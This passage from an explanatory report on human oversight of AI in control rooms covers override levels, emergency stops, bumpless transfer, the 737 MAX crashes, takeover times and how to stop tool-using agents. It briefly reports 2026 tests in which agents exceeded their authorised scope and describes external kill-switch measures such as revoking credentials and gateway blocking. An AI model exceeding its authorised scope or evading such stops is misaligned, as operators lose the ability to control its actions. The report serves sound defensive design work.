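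The number of options the AI shows should depend on how much time the operator has to compare them. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (2026), Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos listened to operators think aloud during two sessions in TenneT's control room. The day before operation, forecasts are uncertain and there is time to explore, so the researchers propose several families of plans for different weather. During the day, operators need a few plans that they can adopt in stages. After a sudden failure, they need one plan within minutes.

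Koster and colleagues also want operators to be able to respond to the system's advice, whereas GridOptions gives advice in one direction only. In their proposed design, an operator could fix the arrangement of one substation and ask for the best plan around it, then have the system raise an alert if new forecasts take the plan outside its limits. So far this is a design with a mocked-up screen, and its effect on operators' decisions is unknown.

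Operators' objections can also improve the options before they appear on screen. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (2026), Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues asked operators whether they would switch to proposed arrangements of the grid and, if not, why. They turned the answers into constraints for the software. At the reservoir, operators asked the same question might explain that nobody on the night shift would start three pumps together because the old pipe under the high street has burst twice.

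### Deciding before seeing the advice

Each of these designs can fail if the operator reads the AI's answer first and then looks for reasons to agree. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways to prevent this. Their 199 online participants chose ingredients to lower a meal's carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw the advice at once with an explanation. Others had to choose for themselves first, wait for the advice, or ask for it.

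Taken together, the three designs that made people think first reduced how often they accepted wrong advice, compared with showing the advice immediately with an explanation, but did not eliminate the problem. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, so a designer who asks operators which display they like may choose one that protects them less.

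In their 2025 framework for critical infrastructure, Leyli-abadi and colleagues include this approach under support that requires people to reflect or contribute, one of four ways an AI can help. It suits decisions that are infrequent and leave time to think. At the reservoir, the operator could enter a target each evening before seeing the recommender's. An operator who enters 3.5 m and then sees 2.6 m has a reason to check the inputs. Doing this for 96 proposals a day would be too much work, and after a burst main it would take time the operator doesn't have.

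### Paper, screen and AI guidance in a simulated plant

The experiments with flats, reviews and meals leave out the stress of handling a failing process. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by examining how 92 people, mostly chemical-engineering students, handled three faults in a formaldehyde-plant simulator. The first two involved falling pressure in a methanol tank. The third threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms.

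The researchers divided the participants into four groups and gave each group one more aid than the last. The first had unranked alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarms ranked by importance, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth also had AI guidance, which named the fault, its likely consequences and a short list of steps. The analysis covered 87 people:

| Aid added | Two simpler faults | Reactor fault with alarm flood |
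|---|---|---|
| Ranked alarms | Few differences | Fewer errors |
| Screen instead of paper procedures | Faster response to the first fault, more consistent results on the second | Little difference |
| AI guidance | Faster reaction and recovery | More alarms acknowledged, no other significant difference |

AI guidance made people faster on the simpler faults, but it did not significantly change the error rate on any of the three faults. Only ranking the alarms, which needs no AI, significantly changed the error rate. That result is uncertain, because the researchers made nearly a hundred comparisons and a few would look significant by chance. Still, the results give no reason to buy AI guidance before ranking the alarms.

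Mietkiewicz and colleagues compare people with and without AI guidance. The two groups appear to come from the same experiment, so the results do not count as separate confirmation. On the first fault, people with guidance took an average of 107 seconds to switch the faulty equipment to manual, compared with 276 seconds for people without it. On the second fault, the averages were 63 seconds with guidance and 267 without. On the reactor fault, they were 117 and 190 seconds, but results varied so much that the difference was not significant.

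The group with AI guidance was faster but scored significantly lower on situation awareness, which the researchers measured by asking participants during each fault what was happening and what they expected next. Yet when participants rated their own awareness afterwards, the two groups did not differ significantly. People who followed the AI seem to have understood less without realising it, so self-ratings alone would not have revealed the problem.

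The guidance came from models that the researchers had built for these three faults, so the study cannot show what would happen with a fault the models do not cover. An operator who understands the plant less well would be least able to handle such a fault.

*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), a separate account of the experiment, lists some problems with the screen itself. Several people didn't notice at first that the AI had made a suggestion. Many preferred the ordinary on-screen procedures and turned to the AI only when time was short. Those who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted and gave up on the AI, although its steps were largely a shortened version of the procedure. One person pressed the emergency shutdown while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue.

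Most of these problems are easy to fix. A new proposal needs a visible signal that stays until the operator responds. If the AI shortens a procedure, the screen can show the full procedure with the relevant steps highlighted, so the operator has only one list to follow. Buttons with very different effects should not look alike.

### What the operator must be able to do

A display of any design passes if it lets the operator do three things. The first is to predict roughly what the AI will propose next. An operator who expects a proposal of 3.5 m will notice if the AI proposes 2.6 m or nothing. Proposals are easy to predict when they follow a one-line rule. With a complex model, operators need practice on past cases. If they still cannot predict its proposals to within 20 or 30 cm, they have little basis for calling any of them strange.

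The second is to spot a bad input. The screen must show the most important inputs, with their age and normal range, and flag a doubtful one before the operator reads the proposal. A value within its normal range can still be wrong, like the frozen level sensor's 4.5 m reading, so the screen should also flag a level that does not change as expected from the pump rates.

The operator must also be able to check the proposal against a source that does not depend on the AI. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest a "What If" display that shows the consequences of following the AI's advice, and they note that the model behind their guidance could predict those consequences. The display would help, but if that model is wrong, the same error will affect both the advice and the check. The mock-up avoids this by calculating the second result from the pump rates and a fixed estimate of demand.

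Nobody can check every proposal this way. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three people had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 test answers. Many tried to check them all, at less than 15 seconds each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases and the AI's known weaknesses. A control-room display can help select some of the proposals to check by comparing the two predictions and highlighting the nights when they disagree. It should not select them by the AI's confidence alone, since the confidence of the reservoir's forecast was no lower on the night its temperature reading was three days old.

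## Designing the override

An operator who can see that a 2.6 m target is too low also needs a way to change it. The reservoir's operator might reject tonight's proposal, switch the recommender off for three days or cut the power to the pumps. These actions have very different consequences, so the designer must provide several levels of override and make sure that each one reaches the equipment. The designer must also specify in advance which command takes priority when the operator's conflicts with that of an automatic safeguard.

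### From rejecting a proposal to an emergency stop

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, sorts the ways a person can intervene in an AI's work into six levels, according to how much planning they take. The table lists the reservoir's overrides from mildest to strongest, with the nearest of his levels:

| Override | Example on the reservoir | When it ends | Herrmann's level |
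|---|---|---|---|
| Reject one recommendation | Refuse the 2.6 m target, so the timetable fills to 3.5 m | With the next proposal | 1 |
| Modify it | Change 2.6 m to 3.8 m | With the next proposal | 2 |
| Tighten a limit | Raise the lowest target the AI may set from 3.5 to 4.0 m for a hot weekend | On Monday | 3, or 5 if it starts later |
| Suspend the AI | Accept nothing from the recommender for three days while engineers repair the weather link | At a set time | 1 |
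| Exit to the fallback controller | Let the timetable run the pumps | When an operator hands control back | None |
| Emergency stop | Cut the power to a pump that has caught someone's sleeve | After a manual reset | None |

Herrmann ranks overrides by mental effort, so his order differs from the table's, which goes by strength. Suspending the AI for three days affects three mornings but takes only one decision, the same as rejecting a single proposal. Changing a limit takes more thought because the operator has to anticipate what the AI will do under the new one. At level 4 the operator changes something to see what happens, and at level 6 the change affects several linked processes, as when filling this reservoir leaves less water for the next town. The last two overrides have no level because Herrmann counts only temporary interventions that leave the AI ready to resume.

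He derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test them. He also says that nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind, and that experiments are difficult because the situations that call for an intervention are rare and hard to reproduce. The scale is still useful as a checklist for spotting missing options, such as the intermediate levels in a system that offers only "accept" and "emergency stop".

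Milder overrides matter because people hesitate to use a drastic one. An emergency stop can mean a long and awkward restart, so operators may let a doubtful process continue or find an unofficial workaround. Herrmann describes truck drivers whose automatic brakes react when a car joins the motorway close in front of them. Some drivers switch the brake assistant off near junctions and occasionally forget to switch it back on. He proposes a button that pauses the assistant for a preset time.

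Which override to use depends on how well the operator understands the problem. If the forecast is sound but the town is holding a festival tomorrow, changing one target is enough. If a temperature reading is frozen, suspending the AI is better than rejecting tonight's proposal, because otherwise tomorrow's operator will face the same error. An operator who cannot tell what is wrong should exit to the fallback, because a small correction works only if the rest of the system does.

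Temporary changes also need an end that everyone can see. Herrmann's example is an office coffee machine with a knob for more water. Unless the setting resets after each cup, it will surprise the next person, who expects the usual coffee. A limit that the day shift raised to 4.0 m could surprise the night shift in the same way. If operators raise the limit before every hot weekend, engineers should correct the model so that operators no longer have to.

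### Why stopping the equipment can be dangerous

An emergency stop acts on the machinery, whereas the five milder overrides act on the AI's influence over it. Two standards cover most of the ground. IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways of stopping:

| Stop category | What happens | May serve as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power to the moving parts goes off at once | Yes |
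| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, then the power goes off | Yes |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop and the power stays on | No |

The choice between stop categories 0 and 1 depends on a risk assessment of the machine, according to a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL that cites the standard. The sensor maker wenglor says in *Stop Category* that category 2 is only for changes of operating mode.

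The other standard, ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action start the emergency stop. Nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing the button. The stop must work at all times and override every other function without disabling other protection, such as fire suppression. It must last until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine. A manufacturer cannot use an emergency stop as a substitute for other safeguards.

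The rule about consequences is hard to satisfy in a process that must keep running. Suppose one button cuts the power to all three of the reservoir's pumps, and someone presses it as the morning peak begins, with the level at 3.5 m. The reservoir reaches its minimum 40 minutes later. Even if the operator resets the button immediately, the timer that protects the motors keeps them off for 30 minutes, and the town runs short of water 70 minutes into the peak. The sudden stop may also send a pressure surge through the old pipe under the high street.

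A machine may not stop at once when its power is cut. After a category 0 stop, motion continues until friction overcomes inertia, according to Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops*. Stopping some machines can itself be dangerous. A chemical reactor can overheat without its cooling pump, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. ISO and the European Union's Machinery Regulation both exempt machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

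Despite this, the button should stay in the pump house, where a rotating shaft can injure someone. The designer can limit what each button stops, which ISO calls its span of control. If the button beside pump 2 stops only pump 2, it protects a person caught in that pump just as well, and the reservoir lasts 80 minutes into the peak instead of 40. That leaves the operator some time to ask a neighbouring town for water or to tell large users to cut back.

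The control room needs a separate control, labelled "AI off, timetable on", that leaves the pumps running. It should look and feel different from the emergency stop, so that an operator who only wants to dismiss a bad proposal doesn't accidentally cut off the town's water.

### Getting the correction to the equipment

An override for urgent use should take one obvious action. A person under stress may not find an option three menus deep or remember a password. The European Union requires controls that people can operate without hesitation, loss of time or ambiguity. A raised collar around the button guards against accidental presses better than a confirmation box, which an operator watching the level can easily miss. An accidental press that returns the system to its timetable does little harm.

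The override must also bypass the AI. The designer should put a selector in the pump controller that sets whether the pumps take commands from the recommender, the timetable or the operator. The selector works even if the recommender has crashed or is still sending commands. An "off" button that only sends the recommender a stop message does nothing if the recommender has frozen.

A broken network could still cut the control room off from the selector. To handle this, the pump controller can give the recommender permission for only one 15-minute cycle at a time. If the control room does not renew the permission, the timetable takes over. The European Union has a similar rule for autonomous mobile machines, which must not operate unless the function that lets a person supervise them is active. A second selector in the pump house gives staff another way to override the recommender.

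Commands that the AI sent before the override can still do damage afterwards. Suppose that at 05:15 the recommender sends the pump controller a plan to run all three pumps, stop them at 05:30 to save electricity and restart them at 06:00, when the peak begins. At 05:20, with the reservoir at 2.3 m, the operator sees the plan and switches from the AI to the timetable, which would bring the level to nearly 3.5 m by 06:00. But the plan is still in the pump controller's queue, so the pumps stop at 05:30, and the motor timer prevents the timetable from restarting them before 06:00. The reservoir is at only 2.34 m when the peak begins and reaches its minimum at 07:07, although the operator acted in time and the screen showed that the AI was off.

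To stop the recommender's old commands from taking effect after an operator overrides it, the pump controller can number each period of control. If the recommender's plan carries the number 41, the override raises the number to 42, and the controller then discards every command marked 41, including any still travelling across the network when the operator acted. Commands should also expire, so that an old one cannot take effect after a long interruption.

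The override must also remove the AI's indirect influence, including on any alarm that uses its forecast. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to add the ways an AI system can fail to their existing safety procedures, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the system. Writing those instructions helps designers find connections they have forgotten, because it requires listing everything that uses the AI's output.

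### Who is in control

After an override, everyone affected must be able to see who or what controls the equipment. For the reservoir, the screen might read "Timetable running the pumps since 05:20, AI commands blocked". The display should get this status from the pump controller, not the button, because pressing the button doesn't guarantee that control has changed. If the controller does not confirm the change within a few seconds, the screen should show that the override has failed.

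European Union machinery rules require each position of a mode selector to correspond to a single mode, and the selected mode to override all others except the emergency stop. If a machine can be controlled from several places, using the controls in one place must block those in the others, except for stop controls. So if an engineer in the pump house has taken manual control, operators in the control room should see this and be able to stop a pump but not start one.

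The AI must not regain control without the operator's knowledge. This can easily happen by accident, for example when a server restarts with its old settings, a supplier installs an update, or the network recovers and the recommender resumes where it left off. The simplest protection is to run the timetable after every restart, whatever was running before. The runtime monitor may return control to the recommender after its own intervention, but not after an operator has removed the recommender from control.

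Herrmann would partly disagree, because he wants every intervention to end automatically, with a signal. People forget to switch things back on, as the truck drivers did. His argument is convincing for a brake assistant, where the danger is leaving it off. The reservoir is safe without its recommender, and leaving it off for an extra week wastes only a little electricity, but returning control to it while its temperature reading is still frozen could cause a shortage. Automatic return therefore suits functions that protect people, but for those that mainly save money it is better for an operator to restore control deliberately.

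If an operator suspends the AI for a set period, such as three days, the system can then show a reminder that the AI is off and offer the option to turn it back on. If the AI only gives advice, its recommendations can reappear on the screen without this step, because they have no effect until someone accepts them.

Giving control back to the AI should take more steps than taking it away. Before handing back the pumps, the operator should see why control was taken from the AI, whether anyone has fixed the cause, and what command the AI would issue first. The operator can then keep control if, for example, that command would stop all the pumps half an hour before the peak.

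This difference also helps decide who may do what. Any operator on duty should be able to reject a proposal, tighten a limit or exit to the fallback. Handing control back could require a named shift leader, and widening the AI's limits could require an engineer. Under the European Union's rules, neither operators nor the machine may change settings where the change could create a hazard. Remote staff need even less access. For an autonomous mobile machine, the rules let a remote supervisor only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position and state, and only while the supervisor can see where it is working.

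The system should log every override, with the time, the reservoir level, the AI's proposal, the operator's action and the result. CISA and ASD's ACSC want the AI to have its own identity in the log, distinct from people and ordinary machines, so investigators can tell who or what started a pump. European Union rules require machine makers to enable a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each software upload.

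Herrmann suggests that operators also note their reasons, which engineers can use to improve the AI. They should do this after the override, since having to fill in a form first would delay it. He adds that many employees will only dare to reject an AI's output if their organisation backs them. If managers use the log mainly to question people who overrode the AI, operators will soon override it less often, even when they should.

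### Changing controllers without a jump

An override can itself disturb the process if the new controller starts from the wrong place. Suppose a valve supplies a small treatment tank, and the AI has it 70% open. The level is 0.5 m below its set-point. The fallback controller calculates the valve opening, in percent, as

opening = stored term + 20 × error in metres

The stored term is the part of a PID controller that accumulates past error. It lets the controller hold the valve at whatever opening the process needs, even when the error is zero. With an error of 0.5 m, the second part of the formula contributes 10 points, so the stored term must be 60 for the valve to stay at 70%.

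Suppose instead that the fallback last ran on a quiet night and still has a stored term of 20. When it takes over, it calculates 20 + 10 and closes the valve from 70% to 30%. The tank, already too low, now receives far less water. An operator who sees the level drop immediately after switching the AI off may reasonably conclude that switching it off was a mistake.

Leaving the fallback running in the background does not solve this, because of a problem engineers call windup. The fallback does not control the valve, so its calculations do nothing to reduce the error, and its stored term keeps growing. If the term grows by 2 points a minute for each metre of error, an error of 0.5 m adds 1 point a minute. After 30 minutes the term has risen from 60 to 90, and the fallback would open the valve fully on taking over.

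For a bumpless transfer, the fallback continually works backwards from the valve's actual position:

stored term = actual opening − 20 × error in metres

At 70% open and 0.5 m of error, this gives a stored term of 60, which rises to 64 if the error shrinks to 0.3 m. Whenever the operator switches, the fallback's first command matches the valve's position, and the stored term then begins to change normally. The calculation should use the valve's measured position, not the AI's last command, because the valve may have stuck.

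A smooth transfer also preserves any mistake the AI has made. Suppose the valve is 70% open when it should be at 30%, and the tank is 0.5 m above its set-point. The stored term starts at 80, so the fallback initially holds the valve at 70% and closes it by only 1 percentage point a minute. The fallback closes the valve faster as the level rises, but the tank may overflow in the meantime. The operator therefore needs to be able to enter 30% directly and have the valve close as fast as the pipe can safely withstand. An emergency stop should also bypass the smooth transfer.

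Returning to AI control needs similar care, but many learned controllers have no stored term to adjust. The designer can instead limit how fast the AI's commands move the valve. If the valve is at 70% and the AI commands 45%, a limit of 5 percentage points a minute spreads the change over five minutes, and the operator can still intervene during that time.

The reservoir's pumps are either on or off, so the timetable should begin with the pumps that are already running. A transfer that stopped all three and then restarted them would trigger the motor timer and leave the reservoir without pumps for 30 minutes. At the start of the peak, the reservoir would lose more than a metre of water in that time.

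### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, although the cockpit had switches that could disconnect the automation responsible. The system, called MCAS, followed a fixed rule that engineers had written and did not use AI. When a sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

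On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Pilots could counter MCAS with electric trim switches on the control wheel, which moved the stabiliser back. But these corrections didn't last, because MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilots released the switches, according to the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee (2019). MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain kept correcting it, then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

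The lasting override was a pair of cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. A different crew had used them on the same aircraft the day before and landed safely, but the crew of Flight 610 did not use them. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals, and the faulty sensor was also setting off several other warnings. Pulling back on the control column, a more natural reaction, did not stop MCAS. On earlier 737s it stopped automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing had disabled this feature for MCAS because it would have kept the system from working.

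The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used the cutout switches in March 2019. According to the preliminary report of Ethiopia's accident investigators (2019), MCAS issued another command afterwards, but the stabiliser did not move. The override had disconnected the automation without undoing MCAS's earlier changes to the stabiliser, which was still pushing the nose down.

The cutout had also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that one of the two switches on the previous generation of the 737 disconnected only the automatic commands, but either switch on the MAX disconnected both the automatic commands and the pilots' electric trim. The pilots could move the stabiliser only by hand, using a wheel beside their seats. The first officer tried it and reported that it was not working.

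The force needed to turn that wheel depends on the air load on the tail, which increases roughly with the square of the speed and is about twice as high at 340 knots as at 240. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying faster than its 340-knot limit. The pilots added to the load on the stabiliser by pulling back on the column to keep the nose up. The flight recorder shows the electric trim working again after more than two minutes, so the crew had presumably reconnected it. They made two brief corrections. MCAS activated again within about ten seconds, and the aircraft did not recover.

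Ethiopia's final report blamed MCAS. In its comments, the NTSB agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down but wanted the probable cause to include the crew's handling of trim and thrust. Better handling might well have saved the aircraft. Still, a designer should not rely on an override that works only if the crew makes several other correct decisions while warnings are sounding.

The US Federal Aviation Administration approved a revised MCAS design in 2020. The system now compares both sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column. Under the new procedure, crews slow down if the trim wheel is hard to turn, and both pilots may need to turn it together. For other systems, the important test is whether the operator can undo the automation's actions with the controls that remain after disconnecting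 it.

### Who has the last word

In the 737 MAX, automation repeatedly undid the pilots' corrections. Many people conclude that the operator should always have the last word. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that in high-risk work an AI should only support a person who makes the final decision and can reject or change its output. That decision must also take effect, so the system must not overrule the person's changes. Part of their reason is that nobody can fairly hold operators responsible for something they could not prevent. Operators may also know things that no sensor measures.

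The first reason to let a system act on its own is that a person may be unable to act or about to make a fatal mistake. The system that saved the unconscious F-16 pilot could not have waited for the pilot's approval. Its designers put doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way ahead of preventing a collision. It therefore acts only at the last moment, after a pilot in control would normally have pulled up, and a conscious pilot can override it. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

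Airbus's envelope protection keeps an aircraft within limits on its angle to the airflow, its bank and the load on its structure. In normal operation, pilots cannot exceed these limits however hard they move the stick. This lets a frightened pilot demand the strongest possible manoeuvre without stalling or damaging the aircraft. On the Boeing 777, the controls become heavier near the limits, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can exceed them.

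Hard limits depend on good data. In October 2008, false readings from one unit led the computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 to treat normal level flight as an emergency and push the nose down twice. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2011). The captain pulled back on his stick to bring the nose up, but reported that this seemed to have no effect at first.

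European Union law does not settle whether the operator or the machine should have final control. People must be able at all times to correct a machine with self-evolving behaviour to keep it safe, but an autonomous mobile machine must carry out its own safety functions even when a remote supervisor gives it orders.

Designers can decide which limits an operator may override by asking whether anyone could have a good reason to cross them. There is no good reason to pump water into a full reservoir, so the float switch can safely overrule the operator. But an operator could have a good reason to cross the lower limit. If a chemical spill contaminates the supply, letting the reservoir run dry may be better than filling it, and a monitor that started the pumps anyway would send contaminated water to the town. The time available also matters, because people can discuss a shortage that is 40 minutes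 away but not a collision that is two seconds away.

For the reservoir, this leads to the following order:

| Conflict | Which command counts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and recommender | The operator's | The timetable is safe, so rejecting the AI costs little |
| Operator and runtime monitor | The operator's, after a warning that gives the time of the predicted shortage | The operator may know about contamination or a burst main |
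| Operator and float switch | The float switch's | Nobody needs to overfill the reservoir |
| Emergency stop and any command to run a pump | The emergency stop | Someone may be in danger |

Even the float switch needs an override, because it can stick and keep the pumps off during the peak. A locked bypass in the pump house would let staff look at the water before using the bypass. Operators could not activate it from the control room, where they might be relying on the same false reading as the AI.

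### Stopping an agent that uses tools

A recommender that only proposes pump settings has few ways to act, but an agent may also be able to order parts, send messages, change settings and pass work to other agents. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes an agent as a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. Telling the model to stop achieves little if the harness still lets it use those files, accounts and tools. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* recounts that, in 2026, several organisations reported tests in which agents exceeded their authorised scope.

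The stop must therefore work from outside, by taking away the agent's access. According to Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that emergency controls may have to cut an agent's network access and its link to the computers running the model, as well as stopping its processes. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the centre also warns against relying solely on safeguards built into the model. The centre recommends blocking network connections by default where possible and permitting only those the agent needs.

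Work that the agent has already handed on is harder to stop. Suppose the reservoir has an agent that plans maintenance. At 21:00 it books a contractor to take pump 3 out of service at 06:00 the next morning. At 22:00 the operator notices that the agent is using an old demand table and switches it off. The booking is still in the contractor's system, so the contractor arrives and isolates the pump. With two pumps and a starting level of 3.5 m, the reservoir reaches its minimum 80 minutes into the peak.

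Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, makes two useful suggestions. An agent's credentials, the digital keys that give it access, should expire at the end of the job, and any agent it passes work to should have the same limits. Operators will also find it easier to stop an agent if all its requests go through a gateway, a separate program that checks and records them. Pressing "stop" could then start these steps, none of which needs the agent's cooperation:

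1. The gateway refuses all new requests from the agent and from any agent working for it.
2. The access system cancels their credentials, including those for outside services.
3. The gateway cancels every queued job in its records and asks each receiving system to confirm.
4. The screen lists what the gateway could not cancel, such as messages to people, completed orders and changed settings.
5. The operator deals with that list, starting with whatever could affect the process soonest.

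The list would show the contractor's booking, and the operator would have all night to phone the contractor. Without the list, the agent's status could correctly read "stopped" while work it had started continued elsewhere. The confirmation in step 3 must come from the system that would carry out the job, because the agent's record of what it has cancelled may be wrong.

Cutting off an agent's access can also leave a job half done, much as a category 0 stop leaves a machine wherever it comes to rest. Suppose an agent is switching water from one filter to another, and the operator stops it after it closes the first filter's valve but before it opens the second filter's. No water then reaches the reservoir. The designer can avoid this by letting the agent request a filter change but not operate the valves. An ordinary controller then carries out the whole sequence, and finishes or reverses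 it if the agent is disconnected.

The design should also make clear who may press the button. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the supplier or the customer's head of IT should have that authority when AI is part of a company's software. In a control room, neither may be available at 05:20. The supplier can shut down its model and the IT department can repair the connection later, but the operator on duty must be able to disconnect the agent from the plant without asking either.

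## Checking that the operator has time to take over

Even a working override can fail to prevent harm if the operator uses it too late. For each wrong command the AI could give, the designer therefore has to compare the time budget with the takeover time. Both start at the first sign of trouble. The time budget ends at the last moment when a correction would still keep the process within its safe limits, while the takeover time ends when the operator's correction takes effect on the equipment. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), Liang, Calvert and van Lint review research on drivers who take over from automated cars, and they call the time budget minus the takeover time the "takeover buffer". If the buffer is negative, the operator cannot prevent the harm.

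### The reservoir's time budget

An operator may have to step in long before the process reaches its limit. Suppose the recommender wrongly stops all three pumps as the morning peak begins, with the reservoir at 3.5 m. The reservoir would reach its minimum level after 40 minutes, but the operator has only 13 minutes to restart the pumps, because during the peak the level keeps falling even after they restart.

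With all three pumps running throughout, the peak has to start at 3.0 m. Each hour without pumps costs another 2.25 m, the difference between falling at 3.0 m an hour and falling at 0.75. So if the takeover time is d hours, the level at the start of the peak must be at least

3.0 + 2.25d metres

| Takeover time | Lowest safe level at the start of the peak |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes, from the control room | 3.45 m |
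| 30 minutes | 4.13 m |
| 40 minutes, with a visit to the pump house | 4.50 m |
| 53 minutes | 5.00 m, where the reservoir overflows |

If the takeover takes longer than 53 minutes, no starting level is high enough.

The designer needs to calculate how long the operator has to take over for each wrong command and time of day. If the recommender stops the pumps in the afternoon, with the level at 2.0 m, the operator has 20 minutes. If it runs all three pumps at night and a high-level alarm sounds at 4.5 m, the reservoir overflows 17 minutes after the alarm.

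These budgets also show whether an alarm would sound early enough. If the pumps stopped at the start of the peak, a low-level alarm set at 2.0 m would sound 30 minutes later, about 17 minutes too late to prevent a shortage.

### Measuring the takeover time

It is easier to measure a takeover, and to shorten it, in parts. For the pumps that stop at the start of the peak, the parts might be:

| Part | What happens | How to measure it | Minutes |
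|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The operator sees that the pumps have stopped | From the alarm to the first action on the screen | 2 |
| Diagnose | The operator works out that the recommender stopped them | In a simulator, until the operator names the cause | 5 |
| Decide | The operator chooses to switch to the timetable | From naming the cause to reaching for the control | 2 |
| Act | The operator makes the switch | From the control system's log | 1 |
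| Equipment responds | The pumps start and reach full flow | On the real pumps, with a flow meter | 2 |

The total is 12 minutes, which leaves a buffer of just over a minute. If someone has to drive to the pump house to reset a motor, acting takes 29 minutes instead of one, and the total rises to 40.

A designer who times only the operator can miss a longer delay in the equipment. After a stop, the motor timer keeps the pumps off for 30 minutes, however quickly the operator reacts. The peak would then have to start at 4.13 m or more, so the timetable's 3.5 m is not enough.

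Plants already record much of the data needed for such measurements. In their formaldehyde-plant simulator, Amazu and colleagues used the logs to measure three intervals, each starting when the fault began rather than when the operator noticed it. For the first fault, reaction time ended when the participant switched a valve to manual, response time when the participant last adjusted it, and recovery time when the pressure alarm cleared. A designer who used only the reaction time would leave out the time operators need to correct the fault.

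Amazu and colleagues graded recovery on the two simpler faults by comparing participants with one another, so the fastest quarter counted as "optimal" and the slower half as "poor". That is reasonable for comparing screens, but an assessor has to compare each recovery time with the time the process allows, because even the fastest quarter may be too slow.

### The slowest credible operator

Suppose ten operators face the stopped pumps in a simulator, without the motor timer, and take 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 12 and 17 minutes. The average of 9 minutes is within the budget of 13, but the slowest operator would have left the town short of water. To give that operator enough time, the peak would have to start at 3.64 m.

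Most operators usually take over in about the same time, but a few are much slower. Liang and colleagues warn that a time budget based on the average can leave the slower people without enough time to act. The designer should plan for the slowest credible operator, meaning the slowest person the owner could reasonably expect to be on duty, in the worst conditions that person could reasonably face. At the reservoir, this might be a new employee, alone at the end of a night shift, who is on the phone about a burst main when the pumps stop.

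The reservoir's peak begins at 06:00, when the night shift is tired and may be about to hand over. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) advises owners to keep critical work away from night shifts and handovers, and notes that the accidents at Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Bhopal all happened at night.

Untested estimates of how quickly operators will take over are likely to be too optimistic. Boeing, for example, assumed that 737 MAX pilots would counter a wrong stabiliser movement within seconds. Trials can also give times that are too short if the participants know what is coming, so the time to use is from each participant's first response to an unannounced fault.

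### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have measured takeover times most often in cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In most of them, the car asked the driver to take over, and researchers measured the time until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies' 520 average times, one for each set of conditions, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

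Experiments that changed one condition at a time showed what made drivers slower or faster:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| A request by sound or by vibration, not only on a screen | 1.41 seconds faster |

The last result comes from only a few studies. The first result probably means that drivers with more time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their position, so a slow takeover is not always bad. A fast takeover can be dangerous if the driver brakes or swerves too hard.

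Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis cannot establish how long a safe time budget is. Crashes depend on the rare, very slow driver, such as one who has fallen asleep, and not on the average driver. The averages are also too low because they leave out drivers who never responded. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where nobody can get hurt.

Newer results don't agree on a safe budget either. The experiments that Liang and colleagues list tested budgets from 2 to 60 seconds, and the recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15. The most common choice is 7 seconds, though drivers in the first test of it still had a poor grasp of the situation. In an experiment by Wu, Yao and colleagues (2024), drivers with budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds took over after an average of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds, respectively. The researchers recommended the 15-second budget.

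Takeover times can be shorter on real roads. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. Those drivers were presumably testing the cars and watching the road, and a company cannot assume that its operators will be as attentive.

### The death in Tempe

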